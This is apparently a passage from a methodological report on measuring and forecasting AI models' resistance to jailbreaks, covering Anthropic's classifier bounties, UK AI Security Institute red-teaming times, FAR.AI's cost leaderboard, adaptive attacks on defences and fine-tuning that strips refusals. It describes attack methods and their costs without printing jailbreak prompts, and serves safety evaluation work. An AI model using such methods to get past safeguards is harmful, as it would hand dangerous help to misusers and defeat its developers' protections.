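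In the demonstration, an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough to pass, but a criminal would have no such grader. Someone who doesn't know chemistry can't tell a correct recipe from a plausible wrong one, and Anthropic points out that they could only find out by following the instructions, which would be slow and dangerous. Participants got a quick reply from the grader instead, so they could discard a failed idea and try another.

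Participants in the prototype test had received a milder version of this help. For most of the programme, they learned which answers had passed and could then resubmit once. Some also learned to satisfy the checklist without getting much useful information. Sharma and colleagues examined high-scoring answers by hand and found that many contained the expected terms but not the steps or context needed to act on them. The grader thus helped attackers find real weaknesses, but also credited answers that weren't dangerous.

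The grader made mistakes in the other direction too. During the demonstration it refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimates that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. The company regraded the work of two people who had passed seven levels but not the eighth, and the number who passed all eight stayed at four.

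Anthropic also left the filters unchanged for the whole week. In ordinary service, it could watch for users who repeatedly set off the filters and repair any weakness it found. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) suggests a way to include such repairs in a test. Its hypothetical developer updates the safeguards every 24 hours, or sooner if a red-teamer has already got as many answers as a real user could use in a day. Without the second condition, a red-teamer who found a universal jailbreak could get through a whole list of prepared questions before the first repair.

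Some testers give attackers this kind of help on purpose. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving a red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or filters set to a looser threshold, because a real attacker might put in much more effort than the red team. This is sensible for finding weaknesses, but it makes hours of red-teaming harder to interpret. An attacker can do more in an hour with a grader than without one, and neither of Anthropic's tests measured how much more.

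### What the hours show about the rate of breaks

Suppose that people find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and that one discovery doesn't affect the next. The chance of finding none in T hours is then

P(no break in T hours) = e^(−λT)

As with failed attempts, setting this probability to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

For the prototype's 3,000 hours, the upper bound on the rate is one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. With the central estimate of 4,720 hours, the bound is about one per 1,600 hours.

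The demonstration produced one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours. If that was the true rate for the prototype as well, the chance of finding none in 3,000 hours was

e^(−3000/3700) ≈ 44%

So a test like the prototype's would have ended without a break almost half the time even if the prototype had been no harder to break than the demonstration system. At 4,720 hours, the chance of no break is 28%, so a clean record would still not be surprising. The prototype's clean record is therefore compatible with the break in the demonstration.

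The calculation shows only that luck is enough to explain the difference in results, not that the two systems were equally strong. The systems were different, and the demonstration used different questions about a narrower subject. A single break is also a poor basis for estimating a rate. With the 95% standard applied at each end, the demonstration's result is consistent with any rate from one universal jailbreak per 780 hours to one per 72,000 hours.

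The choice of success criterion has a larger effect than the uncertainty about the prototype's hours. If the borderline jailbreak counts as universal, there were two breaks in the demonstration, and the chance of no breaks in a 3,000-hour test at that rate falls to 20%. If everyone who passed all the levels counts, there were four, and the chance falls to 4%. A critic could use the broadest definition to argue that the prototype really was harder to break, or that its test was easier to survive, but would have to apply the same definition to both tests. Sharma and colleagues did combine all of each participant's reports in the prototype's test, and nobody got fully detailed answers to more than six of the ten questions.

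Even a prediction with a limit in hours could be impossible to score from these figures. Suppose a forecaster had predicted that the demonstration system would withstand 3,000 hours of attack. If participants worked equally long each day, they reached 2,640 hours at the end of the fifth day and 3,170 at the end of the sixth. Anthropic reports that the successes came on the sixth and seventh days, so the universal jailbreak could have come before or after the 3,000th hour. Scoring the prediction would require a record of the total hours worked when the universal jailbreak succeeded.

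The dates also cast doubt on the constant rate. If successes were independent and equally likely on any day, the chance that all four would fall on the last two days is (2/7)⁴, or less than 1%. The prizes may have drawn more effort later in the week, but attackers also learn which ideas fail, and in this game they had to pass the early levels before trying the later ones. An attacker's 30th hour may therefore be far more productive than the first, in which case 3,000 hours from 183 people is a weaker test than 3,000 hours from ten people of the same ability.

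### The successor system

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) support that suspicion in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first retested the older design, which uses one filter for the user's question and another for the model's answer, this time setting it to refuse few harmless requests. Participants found four jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions, and reported that each took an average of 27 hours to find. Participants in the prototype test had spent an average of 16 to 26 hours each, so many may have stopped before they could have found anything similar.

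Cunningham and colleagues then replaced both filters with a single one that reads the question and answer together. Participants found one universal jailbreak in this system, after 100 hours. A further redesign, which the researchers call the production-grade system, combined a check of the model's internal activity that uses very little compute with a more careful filter for suspicious conversations. They estimate that people attacked it for 1,736 hours, making about 198,000 attempts, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. The most serious result was an attack that took 30 hours to find and worked on more than five of the eight questions.

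| Test | Estimated hours | Questions | Top prize | Universal jailbreaks | Highest plausible rate (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | over 3,000 | 10 | $15,000 | 0 | one per 1,000 hours |
| Public demonstration | 3,700 | 8 | $20,000 | 1 | one per 780 hours |
| Production-grade system | 1,736 | 8 | $35,000 | 0 | one per 580 hours |

The production-grade system has the weakest bound of the three because people spent the least time attacking it, so the bound doesn't show that it is the weakest system. The hours are also not quite comparable, since Cunningham and colleagues counted time in five-minute blocks, which leave out long stretches of thinking between queries. Participants could also earn a larger reward, and the researchers gave them practice questions with the matching checklists.

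Cunningham and colleagues prefer to compare systems by the number of serious attacks per thousand attempts, counting an attack as serious if it works on more than five of the eight questions. The older design had 13 in 695,000 attempts, or 0.019 per thousand, and the production-grade system had one in 198,000, or 0.005 per thousand. The new rate is almost four times lower, but it is based on one attack. If both systems broke at the same rate per attempt, the new one would have done at least this well about 15% of the time. The evidence of improvement against universal jailbreaks is no stronger. At the older design's rate of four in 695,000 attempts, 198,000 attempts would produce none about a third of the time.

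There are other reasons to expect the new design to be stronger. For example, it can recognise an answer that looks harmless until it is read alongside the question. The red-teaming results also suggest that the new design is stronger, but they don't prove it. A forecaster who predicted "no universal jailbreak in the next bounty" would have been right about the production-grade system, but might well have been right about the older one too in a test of the same size.

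### Expert hours and crowd hours

Before the production-grade system, Cunningham and colleagues tested an intermediate version with two filters in sequence. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts on it without finding a universal jailbreak. According to a footnote, experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks in this version, with substantial effort and automated tools. A prediction that "red-teamers will not find a universal jailbreak" would therefore have been correct only if it covered just the bounty participants.

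A total number of hours hides this difference because it combines the hours of people who are not equally likely to succeed. Suppose 183 participants each work for 16 hours, about 3,000 hours in total. To find a universal jailbreak, 180 of them would need 20,000 hours each on average, and the other three, who are experts, would need 100. The experts do less than 2% of the work but account for 77% of the expected jailbreaks, and the whole group has a 54% chance of finding none. If only the experts took part and worked for 1,000 hours each, the total would be about the same, but they would almost certainly find one.

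The invented numbers show why a crowd's break rate doesn't apply to a team of specialists. "One break per 1,000 hours" is an average over the people who took part, so changing the mix of people changes the rate, even if the model and its filters stay the same. A forecaster who gives only the total hours hasn't specified whether the three best attackers will take part.

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Breaking Anthropic's classifiers with it took about $330 and 660,000 queries, well within a budget of $1,000 for a single run. But specialists had first spent months developing the method, and $1,000 would not have come close to covering that work. Anyone specifying an attacker's budget therefore has to state whether it includes development. The answer may also change with time, because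 an attacker who obtains a finished method doesn't have to develop it.

Researchers whose accounts are exempt from bans can send hundreds of thousands of queries, even though many will set off the filters. An ordinary customer who tried this would risk being banned long before finishing, and opening new accounts would take time and money not included in the $330. The institute's result therefore disproves a prediction about researchers with exempt accounts, but one about criminals with ordinary accounts could still hold.

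### Whether the 2025 paper had limited its claim

Anthropic could answer that Sharma and colleagues never promised protection against specialists with automated tools. Their paper partly supports this answer. It focuses mainly on non-experts who need a model's help to carry out complicated scientific work. The researchers concentrated on universal jailbreaks because such people need help at many steps and can't check the answers. The researchers also wrote that their participants represented only some of the possible adversaries, and that further testing would probably reveal weaknesses.

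However, this limits who would use the dangerous information more than who would find the jailbreak. An expert in language models can find a jailbreak and pass it to someone who has never jailbroken anything. The paper's definition of a universal jailbreak explicitly allows for automated methods, and Anthropic recruited experienced red-teamers for the test. So the paper does not restrict its claim to unskilled attackers.

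Its main result is only that these participants found no universal jailbreak in the estimated time, and the institute's later success doesn't contradict that. The paper also concludes that defending against universal jailbreaks while keeping a model usable is "tractable", without specifying the attacker. Readers who take this conclusion to be about bounty participants can regard it as unaffected, but those who take it to cover any capable attacker will think the automated attack has seriously weakened it.

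### The institute's own times

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. The two times Davies gave in his talk, 10 minutes and more than seven hours for models released six months apart, both come from tests on biological misuse. The institute describes the difference as a 40-fold increase in expert effort. The experts found and applied an attack that was already public for the model that took 10 minutes, but had to invent one for the other model.

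The 10 minutes were therefore spent looking something up, and the seven hours discovering something new. Once an attack is public, the next person may need only minutes, unless the developer has repaired the weakness. A prediction with a limit of one hour could therefore fail because somebody posted an attack online, even if the model hasn't changed. A forecaster can prevent a dispute over such a failure by saying whether the attacker starts with the attacks known on the day of the prediction or on the day of the test.

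Each time also comes from a single search. If discoveries occur at a constant average rate, one seven-hour search is consistent with an average search time from about two hours to well over 200. The difference between the models is probably real, since two equally hard models would produce a 40-fold gap in that direction only about 2% of the time. The size of the difference is much less certain, and another team might have measured a 10-fold or 100-fold gap.

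According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute's researchers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, including tasks in which the model acts over several steps. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies only to the version the researchers attacked and can't be used to score a prediction about the version customers received.

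The figures of six hours for GPT-5.5 and seven for the earlier model don't show that safeguards had stopped improving, because one concerns cyberattacks and the other biology, and the attackers had also changed. Davies said in his talk that his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. He called time "a pretty rough metric" and said the team was working on better ones. If the attackers improve as fast as the safeguards, the time to a jailbreak will stay the same while the system becomes harder for everyone else to break.

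These times come from people who are far from typical users. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes an institute of about 100 employees from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. In a session the reporter watched, four experts used their own algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. An hour of such work includes a lot of automated work and relies on tools the team built earlier. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts to develop a comparable attack, but gives no figure.

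There is no known way to convert expert hours into crowd hours. The crowd in Anthropic's demonstration spent 3,700 hours, more than 500 times the institute's seven, but that ratio doesn't measure how much more effective an expert is. The two efforts involved different models, questions and standards of success, and the seven hours exclude the years of practice before them. A prediction about "100 hours of red-teaming" could mean two weeks of work by one of the institute's experts or an evening each from 30 hobbyists, which are very different threats.

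### Differences between subjects and providers

The prediction should specify the subject as well as the people, because the same experts can need hours for one subject and minutes for another, as Davies's team did with a single model. The UK AI Security Institute attributes such gaps partly to filters that developers build for a single subject. It also suggests that some subjects are easier to defend because they have fewer harmless uses. For example, a filter can block most detailed questions about making a pathogen more dangerous without annoying many people, but questions about software vulnerabilities often come from people who fix them.

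Requests within a subject also differ in difficulty. The institute found that some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. In Anthropic's prototype test, only four reports contained a successful jailbreak for the hardest of the ten questions, while more than 30 contained one for the easiest. A universal jailbreak has to work on every question, so the time it takes to find one depends mostly on the hardest questions. Replacing a single question could therefore lengthen or shorten the search considerably. Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of their eight questions between their tests of the earlier and later systems.

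Among recent models from different companies, Davies reported times of about 30 minutes for some and about five hours for others. General ability explains little of such differences. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a difficult science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. The institute thinks the effort a company puts into its safeguards matters much more. Greater intelligence is therefore a weak reason to expect the next model to hold out longer. A forecaster would do better to find out which filters the company plans to use and which subjects they will cover.

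## Computing power, money and the freedom to adapt

An automated attack can run unattended, so a limit on an expert's hours of work barely restricts it. The main expenses are instead computing power and fees for access to the model. Some researchers add up these costs to measure how expensive a model is to break, while others give attackers ample resources and test only whether the model can be broken. Either result can change completely if attackers are allowed to adapt to the defence.

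### The cost of a break

The simplest measure divides what an attack costs by what it achieves:

cost per break = average spending per request / attack success rate

Suppose an attacker tries 100 harmful requests, spends an average of $2 on each and succeeds with 20 of them. The success rate is 20%, so each success costs an average of $2 / 0.2 = $10. This is the total of $200 divided by 20 successes, so it includes the money spent on the 80 requests that failed.

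Measuring the effort needed to break a model distinguishes between models that have the same attack success rate. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, imagine one model that writes a defamatory article as soon as someone asks and another that refuses nine times and gives in on the tenth attempt. Both have an attack success rate of 100% within ten attempts, but the second takes ten times as much effort to break.

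The cost per break depends partly on when the attacker gives up. Suppose an attempt costs $1, half of the requests break on the first attempt and the other half never break. An attacker who tries each request once pays $2 per break. An attacker who tries up to 100 times pays $1 for each request that breaks and $100 for each one that doesn't, an average of $50.50 per request. This attacker gets no more breaks than the first but pays $101 for each, although neither the model nor the attack has changed. A published cost per break therefore means little without the spending limit per request.

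The figure also becomes unstable when breaks are rare. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a model to consider where a conversation is heading before it answers. For each of seven attacks, they divided the trained model's effort per break by the original model's, and found that a break took between 3.1 and 122 times as much effort after training. But the attack with the ratio of 122 succeeded on only two of 120 requests (1.7%). One more success would have cut the ratio to about 80, and one fewer would have doubled it. The unit of effort also varied by attack (turns, whole attempts or search steps), so the seven ratios can't be averaged into a general figure.

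A universal jailbreak lowers the cost per request because the attacker pays for the search only once. If the search costs $10,000 and the jailbreak then works on 1,000 requests, the search adds $10 to the cost of each. If the finder publishes the jailbreak, other people can get the same answers for the price of the queries.

### Counting operations or counting calls

Dollars depend on prices, which change, so some researchers prefer to count the computing itself. Ehghaghi and colleagues count floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs. Running a language model takes roughly

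2 × N × L

operations, where N is the number of weights in the model and L is the number of tokens it processes. The researchers add up the operations of the tested model, of any model that helps write the attack and of the judge. They take the idea from cryptography, where the "work factor" of a system is the amount of computing an attacker needs to breach it.

Three attacks each had up to ten steps per request. One used ready-made templates, another had a second model rewrite the prompt after each refusal, and the third, called GCG, used the tested model's weights to search for text that would make it comply. Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, complied with 94% of the requests under the template attack, 97% under the rewriting attack and 73% under GCG. To succeed on half of the requests, the templates needed 23 trillion operations, the rewriting attack 39 trillion and GCG 400 trillion. This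 difference does not show in a count of steps because GCG tries 128 candidate changes within each step.

Counting operations can also exaggerate how much more robust a larger model is. GCG needed 20 times as many operations to break half the requests on the 7B model as on a version with 0.5 billion weights. Most of this increase comes from running a bigger model, which has about 14 times as many weights, so each token takes about 14 times as many operations to process. Only a little comes from the attacker having to make more attempts.

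Whether a prediction holds also depends on the choice of attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared the open model Qwen3 4B with a version that had received extra safety training. The training raised the cost of the rewriting attack by about 40% and of the template attack by about 15%, but GCG's success rate within ten steps rose from 36% to 67%. A prediction that safety training would make the model more expensive to break would have been right for the first two attacks and wrong for GCG.

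When an attack did not break half of the requests within ten steps, the researchers recorded its cost as infinite. This result is censored because the test stopped at ten steps, which is short for GCG. According to *The Attacker Moves Second*, the original version of GCG runs for 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, whereas the researchers' ten steps with 128 candidates each make 1,280.

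Outsiders can't do this accounting for a closed model, because the formula requires the number of weights. *Fair ASR* therefore counts attempts, which it calls target calls. Every attack through an ordinary account needs them, the attacker and the provider can both count them, and providers limit them. The study counts calls to the attacker's own model separately.

The two counts can rank attacks in opposite orders, so the ranking, which already changes with the number of attempts, can also change with the unit. Averaged over five models, an attack called ReNeLLM broke 98.7% of requests and used 3.9 target calls per request, or about 4 per break. Best-of-N, the program that sends random variations, broke 81.3% with 42.5 calls per request, or about 52 per break, which is 13 times as many. But ReNeLLM may also call a second model repeatedly to rewrite a prompt before it sends anything to the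 target, while Best-of-N needs no second model.

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, give another reason to count calls to the target, which is that each one gives the provider a chance to notice the attack and stop it. In their scoring system a failure counts as 0 and a success as

1 − 0.2 × (K / N)²

where K is the number of calls after the first and N is the maximum. A success on the first call scores 1, and one that uses every call scores 0.8. For the rewriting attack, the result was exactly 80% of the ordinary success rate on all three models they tested (48% instead of 60% on one of them). The formula must have charged every success for the full 20 steps, because the program always ran to the end. The discount therefore reflects how the program was set up, not how quickly it succeeded. The 20% penalty is also a choice, and Menon and Cheng have yet to test how often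 a real monitoring system would catch such attacks.

An attacker can avoid nearly all calls to the target model by searching for an attack on a different model. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG on one open model and used the resulting text on another, where it succeeded on 15% of requests. A count of target calls leaves out the whole search, which the second model's provider could not have seen.

For a prediction about a closed model, the practical solution is to limit the number of calls to the target model and, separately, the money spent, since both parties can check these amounts. A limit on computing operations is more useful for open models, which attackers can run unobserved on their own hardware.

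### FAR.AI's price list

FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard gives the cost in dollars of jailbreaking leading models. FAR.AI built its attacks from 67 techniques and tested them on requests about five kinds of threat: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. A jailbreak counted as universal if it met FAR.AI's three-quarters threshold on the 72 requests in one of these domains.

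Running every attack on every request would have been very expensive, so FAR.AI tested in stages. An attack had to work on at least half of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones, before it faced the full set. *AI Security Leaderboard* imagines an attacker who saves money in a similar way, and estimates the cost as

price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

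Suppose each attempt costs 2 cents and one candidate jailbreak in 100 is universal. The attacker tries each candidate on 8 requests and, if it does well, on 95 more. If 10% of candidates reach the second set, the attacker makes an average of 17.5 attempts per candidate, which costs 35 cents, and can expect to pay $35 to find a universal jailbreak. Making all 103 attempts on every candidate would raise the expected cost to $206. These estimates need to be corrected upward if the successful candidates are mostly variations on one idea, because a single idea is harder to find by chance than any one of several unrelated ideas.

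FAR.AI calculated the headline prices by dividing the money it had spent on a random search by the number of universal jailbreaks the search found. This gives about $58 for Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The imagined attacker's prices vary by domain and method. A universal jailbreak for cyberattacks on Gemini costs $581 with the preliminary screening and $6,200 without it, so whether a forecast of "more than $1,000" is right depends on whether the attacker screens first.

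These prices are also for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. FAR.AI describes the prices as a fair comparison between models, but not as what a newcomer would pay.

#### What an expert added

The $58 and $278 figures come from 1,000 attacks that a program built by combining techniques at random. An experienced red-teamer then built 500 more from the same techniques, choosing combinations that tend to work in practice.

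| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The raw counts understate the expert's advantage because the expert had half as many tries. An expert attack was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini. Someone with this knowledge would probably succeed on Grok with the first or second candidate and pay far less than $58 in fees. The price excludes the expert's time and experience, although a day of such a person's work would probably cost more than all those fees.

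The expert mostly exploited weaknesses that the random search had already revealed. On Grok and Gemini, the expert did best in the same domains where random attacks did best. For these two models, a cheap random search was therefore a good guide to where an expert would succeed, but not to how often.

#### What the lower bound means

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could not divide by the number found and used the 3/n rule instead. If more than about 0.3% of the possible attacks were universal, a random sample of 1,000 would almost certainly have included one. FAR.AI uses this kind of limit to calculate that finding a universal jailbreak would cost at least $14,200.

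Many undiscovered jailbreaks could still exist within that limit. The 67 techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000. The $14,200 is a lower bound on the average cost, and a lucky attacker would pay less than the average. If the true average were exactly $14,200, an attacker with $5,000 would still have about a 30% chance of success. The prediction that "nobody will break Fable 5 with $5,000 of FAR.AI's attacks" is therefore less safe than the lower bound suggests.

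The same $14,200 appears for every combination of model and domain without a universal jailbreak, including Grok 4.5 and Gemini in biology. The figure can't show whether Fable 5 is harder to break than Grok in biology, or whether either is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The judge may also have missed some jailbreaks. FAR.AI's automatic judge missed 23.6% of the answers that people had identified as successful, and wrongly counted 2.3% of the unsuccessful ones as successful. If those errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73% and fall short of the 75% bar. They can't have been spread that evenly, because 385 expert attacks cleared the bar on Grok 4.5. The miss rate comes entirely from responses by Gemini and an older Grok. When people checked 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, they found no successful jailbreaks, so they could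 not measure how many the judge misses on well-defended models.

#### What the Minimal Standard leaves out

FAR.AI uses the same techniques to define a "Minimal Standard". To meet it, a developer must deploy safeguards that stop these jailbreaks, alone or combined, from reliably getting dangerous help from the model. FAR.AI says a model that fails is certainly not protected by the best available methods, but a model that passes may still be insecure.

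The standard excludes what FAR.AI calls dynamic attacks, which send prompts to the model and use the results to search for better ones. FAR.AI acknowledges that these can be especially effective against the strongest models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. It left them out because running such a search for every attack and every request would cost too much. A criminal needs only one attack that works, and so does not have to run the search for hundreds of attacks as a tester comparing them would.

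One of the excluded methods is the UK AI Security Institute's $330 attack on Anthropic's classifiers. Those classifiers predate Fable 5, so breaking Fable 5 might not cost the same. But because such methods were excluded, $14,200 is a lower bound only for attackers who restrict themselves to FAR.AI's fixed attacks. The prediction that Fable 5 would withstand FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks was correct, but the prediction that breaking it will cost more than $10,000 remains open.

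### What 700,000 GPU-hours bought

Developers can spend much more than this on attacking their own models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. A GPU-hour here is one hour of computing on an Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip, or the equivalent on other chips. A single A100 would need about 80 years to do this much computing. If renting one cost a dollar an hour, the search would cost $700,000, almost 50 times FAR.AI's lower bound.

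FAR.AI's money went mainly on fees for using finished models, while OpenAI's hours also went into developing attacks, so the figures don't show that OpenAI's search was 50 times as thorough. The security vendor Penligent, summarising the card, reports that the program included reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error.

Dividing the GPU-hours by the number of jailbreaks found would not reliably measure the computing power needed per jailbreak either. OpenAI describes reproducing each reported jailbreak, repairing the weakness and testing again. The target therefore becomes harder to break as the search goes on, and the first and last jailbreaks come from different versions of the system. According to Penligent, one attack succeeded 10.0% of the time before OpenAI added further protections and never afterwards. Penligent points out that the later result does not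 cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

OpenAI also used human experts and outside testers, and there is no standard way to convert their work into GPU-hours. A critic might point to the universal jailbreak that AI Frontiers reported for GPT-5.6 Sol and say that 700,000 GPU-hours had failed to secure the model. OpenAI might answer that the search had made such jailbreaks much rarer. A prediction that "GPT-5.6 will withstand extensive red-teaming" can't settle the argument because it doesn't specify whether "extensive" refers to chips or people, or which version of the model they attack.

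The card also reports tests in which simulated attackers probe the model without its full set of safeguards, adapting and escalating over a conversation. A successful attack in these tests counts against a prediction about the model alone, but the filters in the public service might have stopped it.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

OpenAI built its own automated attacker partly because standard tests had become too easy. *GPT-Red* (2026) says that the company's latest models score so well on the commonly used robustness evaluations that the tests no longer reveal differences. A high score on an old list of jailbreaks may show only that the developer has dealt with those jailbreaks.

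*The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025 by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of them had reported attack success rates near zero in their original tests, which used fixed lists of attacks or general-purpose attack programs with little computing power. The researchers chose an attack to suit each defence and gave it far more resources, and most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time.

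Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, try to stop prompt injections by making the user's real instructions more prominent. Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time. An automated search that revised its attacks based on earlier results succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers also held a competition with over 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. The prediction that "prompt injections will succeed less than 5% of the time" could have been defended with the benchmark results or disputed with the search results.

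The researchers checked every successful attack by hand to make sure it had not exploited a flaw in the scoring. They warn against using the figures to rank the defences, because they tested each defence largely as its inventors had.

The study does not separate the effect of adapting from the effect of spending more. The new attackers did both, so the jump from 1% to 95% can't be credited to either alone. A tester could separate the two by giving a general-purpose attack the same computing power as the adapted one. Forecasters therefore have reason to specify both the attacker's freedom to adapt and its budget, since adaptive attackers with ten attempts may do worse than fixed attacks with 10,000.

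#### Two meanings of "adaptive"

A prediction about "adaptive attacks" can cause a dispute, because researchers use the term in two ways. GCG adjusts its text at every step according to how the model reacts, so FAR.AI classes it as dynamic and excludes it. *The Attacker Moves Second* doesn't count the standard GCG program as adaptive, because nobody has redesigned it to get past the specific defence.

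If a defence withstands the standard version of GCG, its developer could claim that it survived an adaptive attack, but *The Attacker Moves Second* would not count that attack as adaptive. A forecaster can avoid this dispute by stating whether attackers may see the model's responses, whether they know how the defence works, and whether they may adapt their method to it.

#### How much the attacker can see

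*The Attacker Moves Second* distinguishes three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights, can observe its internal computations and can calculate how a small change to the input would affect the output. At the second level, the attacker sees only the model's responses and the probabilities it assigned to possible words. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the text of the responses, as an ordinary customer would.

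A successful attack with white-box access refutes a prediction about attacks by customers only if it also works through an ordinary account. Withholding the weights may not help much, though. RPO, one of the 12 defences, adds an optimised instruction to the prompt. An attack that used the model's internals broke it on 96% of requests, and one that learned by trial and error from the model's behaviour succeeded on 98%.

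#### The lesson from image recognition

Researchers had learned to distrust fixed attacks years earlier, while trying to protect programs that recognise images. Small changes to a picture, sometimes invisible to people, can make such a program mistake one object for another. Researchers presented defences against these changes at leading conferences, but variants of simple, known attacks soon defeated them. *The Attacker Moves Second* cites Athalye and colleagues (2018) among the examples and concludes that a convincing test needs strong attackers who adapt to the defence.

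Cheap programs find weaknesses in image classifiers far better than any person can, so a limit on computing power describes most of what an attacker can do. Automated attacks on language models, however, are slow and expensive, and skilled people routinely outperform them. In the competition, people succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks used for comparison succeeded in none. A forecaster who limits only the attacker's computing power therefore leaves out human skill, which may be the attacker's greatest advantage.

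### Whether a break is possible or affordable

*The Attacker Moves Second* follows a long tradition in security by assuming that the attacker knows the system and has plenty of computing power, so that a defence can't pass merely because its testers were weak. The paper accepts that some protection depends on how much computing power an attack needs. For example, nobody can break good encryption by trying every key, because no existing computer is fast enough. But the paper doesn't place similar trust in a defence that a cluster of GPUs can defeat in 24 hours.

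Ehghaghi and colleagues object that real attackers have limited budgets and will give up if an attack costs more than it is worth. On this view, a developer only has to make breaking the model too expensive for the people likely to try, not impossible. They also argue that the inflated claims *The Attacker Moves Second* exposed came from treating all queries as equally costly.

That diagnosis seems only partly right. Counting the computing power used by each query would have shown that the original tests used little, but not that a different attack could succeed. A measurement of the computing power needed per break applies to one attack, and another may need much less. On Qwen2.5 7B, a tester who used only GCG would have estimated that breaking half the requests takes 400 trillion operations, when templates could do it with 23 trillion. The computing power used by the most efficient known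 attack is therefore an upper limit on what a break requires, and it falls whenever someone invents a more efficient one.

The argument from deterrence also works better for some attackers than for others. A fraudster may well move on if a jailbreak costs more than the fraud would earn, but someone planning a mass killing may not weigh the cost against a financial return. Also, only one person has to pay for a universal jailbreak before others can use it.

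When testers have ample resources, nearly every defence fails, which makes the defences hard to compare. If 12 out of 12 break, a buyer can't tell from the result which one would hold out longest against an attacker with $1,000.

The two approaches score different predictions. The table compares the claim that no attack can break a defence with a prediction about one team of testers, who are free to adapt and whose spending is recorded.

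| Result of the test | "No attack can break this defence" | "The team will find no break for under $1,000" |
|---|---|---|
| The team finds its first break after spending $300 | Wrong | Wrong |
| The team finds its first break after spending $50,000 | Wrong | Right |
| The team spends $50,000 without finding a break | Undecided | Right |
| The team runs only fixed attacks and finds no break | Undecided | Not tested |

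Testers with a large budget can check a prediction about a small one if they record how much they had spent when the defence first failed. If they report only that it failed, readers cannot tell whether breaking it took $300 or $50,000. But a well-funded team may work differently from a poor one, for instance by spending its first $10,000 on training a model to write attacks. Its record would then show no break below $1,000, although a team with only $1,000 might have succeeded with a simpler attack.

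## Attackers who can retrain the model

The attackers described so far looked for an input that would make the existing model misbehave. Some could read the model's weights, but none changed them. An attacker who can fine-tune the model does change them, and may then need no jailbreak, because the altered model answers plainly worded harmful requests.

Fine-tuning also makes a prediction ambiguous, because M in the general form stands for the model under test, and fine-tuning turns M into a different model. If the altered version helps with a weapon, the developer can say that the released model never failed, and a critic can reply that anyone could have produced the altered version in an afternoon. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) supports the critic's position for models whose weights the public can download, saying that developers must consider a range of possible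 variants instead of a single system. A forecaster therefore has to say whether the prediction covers altered copies and, if so, which alterations count.

### Downloadable weights and fine-tuning services

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download these open-weight models and train them further on their own computers. Others keep the weights private but sell fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads examples, the developer trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer can use the copy without receiving its weights.

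A company that runs such a service can reject suspicious examples, restrict the training settings, filter the copy's answers and close the customer's account. It can't do any of this once people have downloaded the weights. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that a developer can't restrict access to weights that are already public, or control the inputs and outputs of a model running on somebody else's machine. The developer also can't recall the copies if it discovers a weakness.

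Fine-tuning services had serious weaknesses too, at least in 2023. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public service. They could choose only the training examples and the number of passes through them. Training on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, made the model comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Ten other examples with no explicitly harmful content had much the same effect, and a filter for dangerous text could easily miss them. Both kinds of training also removed the refusals of Llama 2, an open-weight model.

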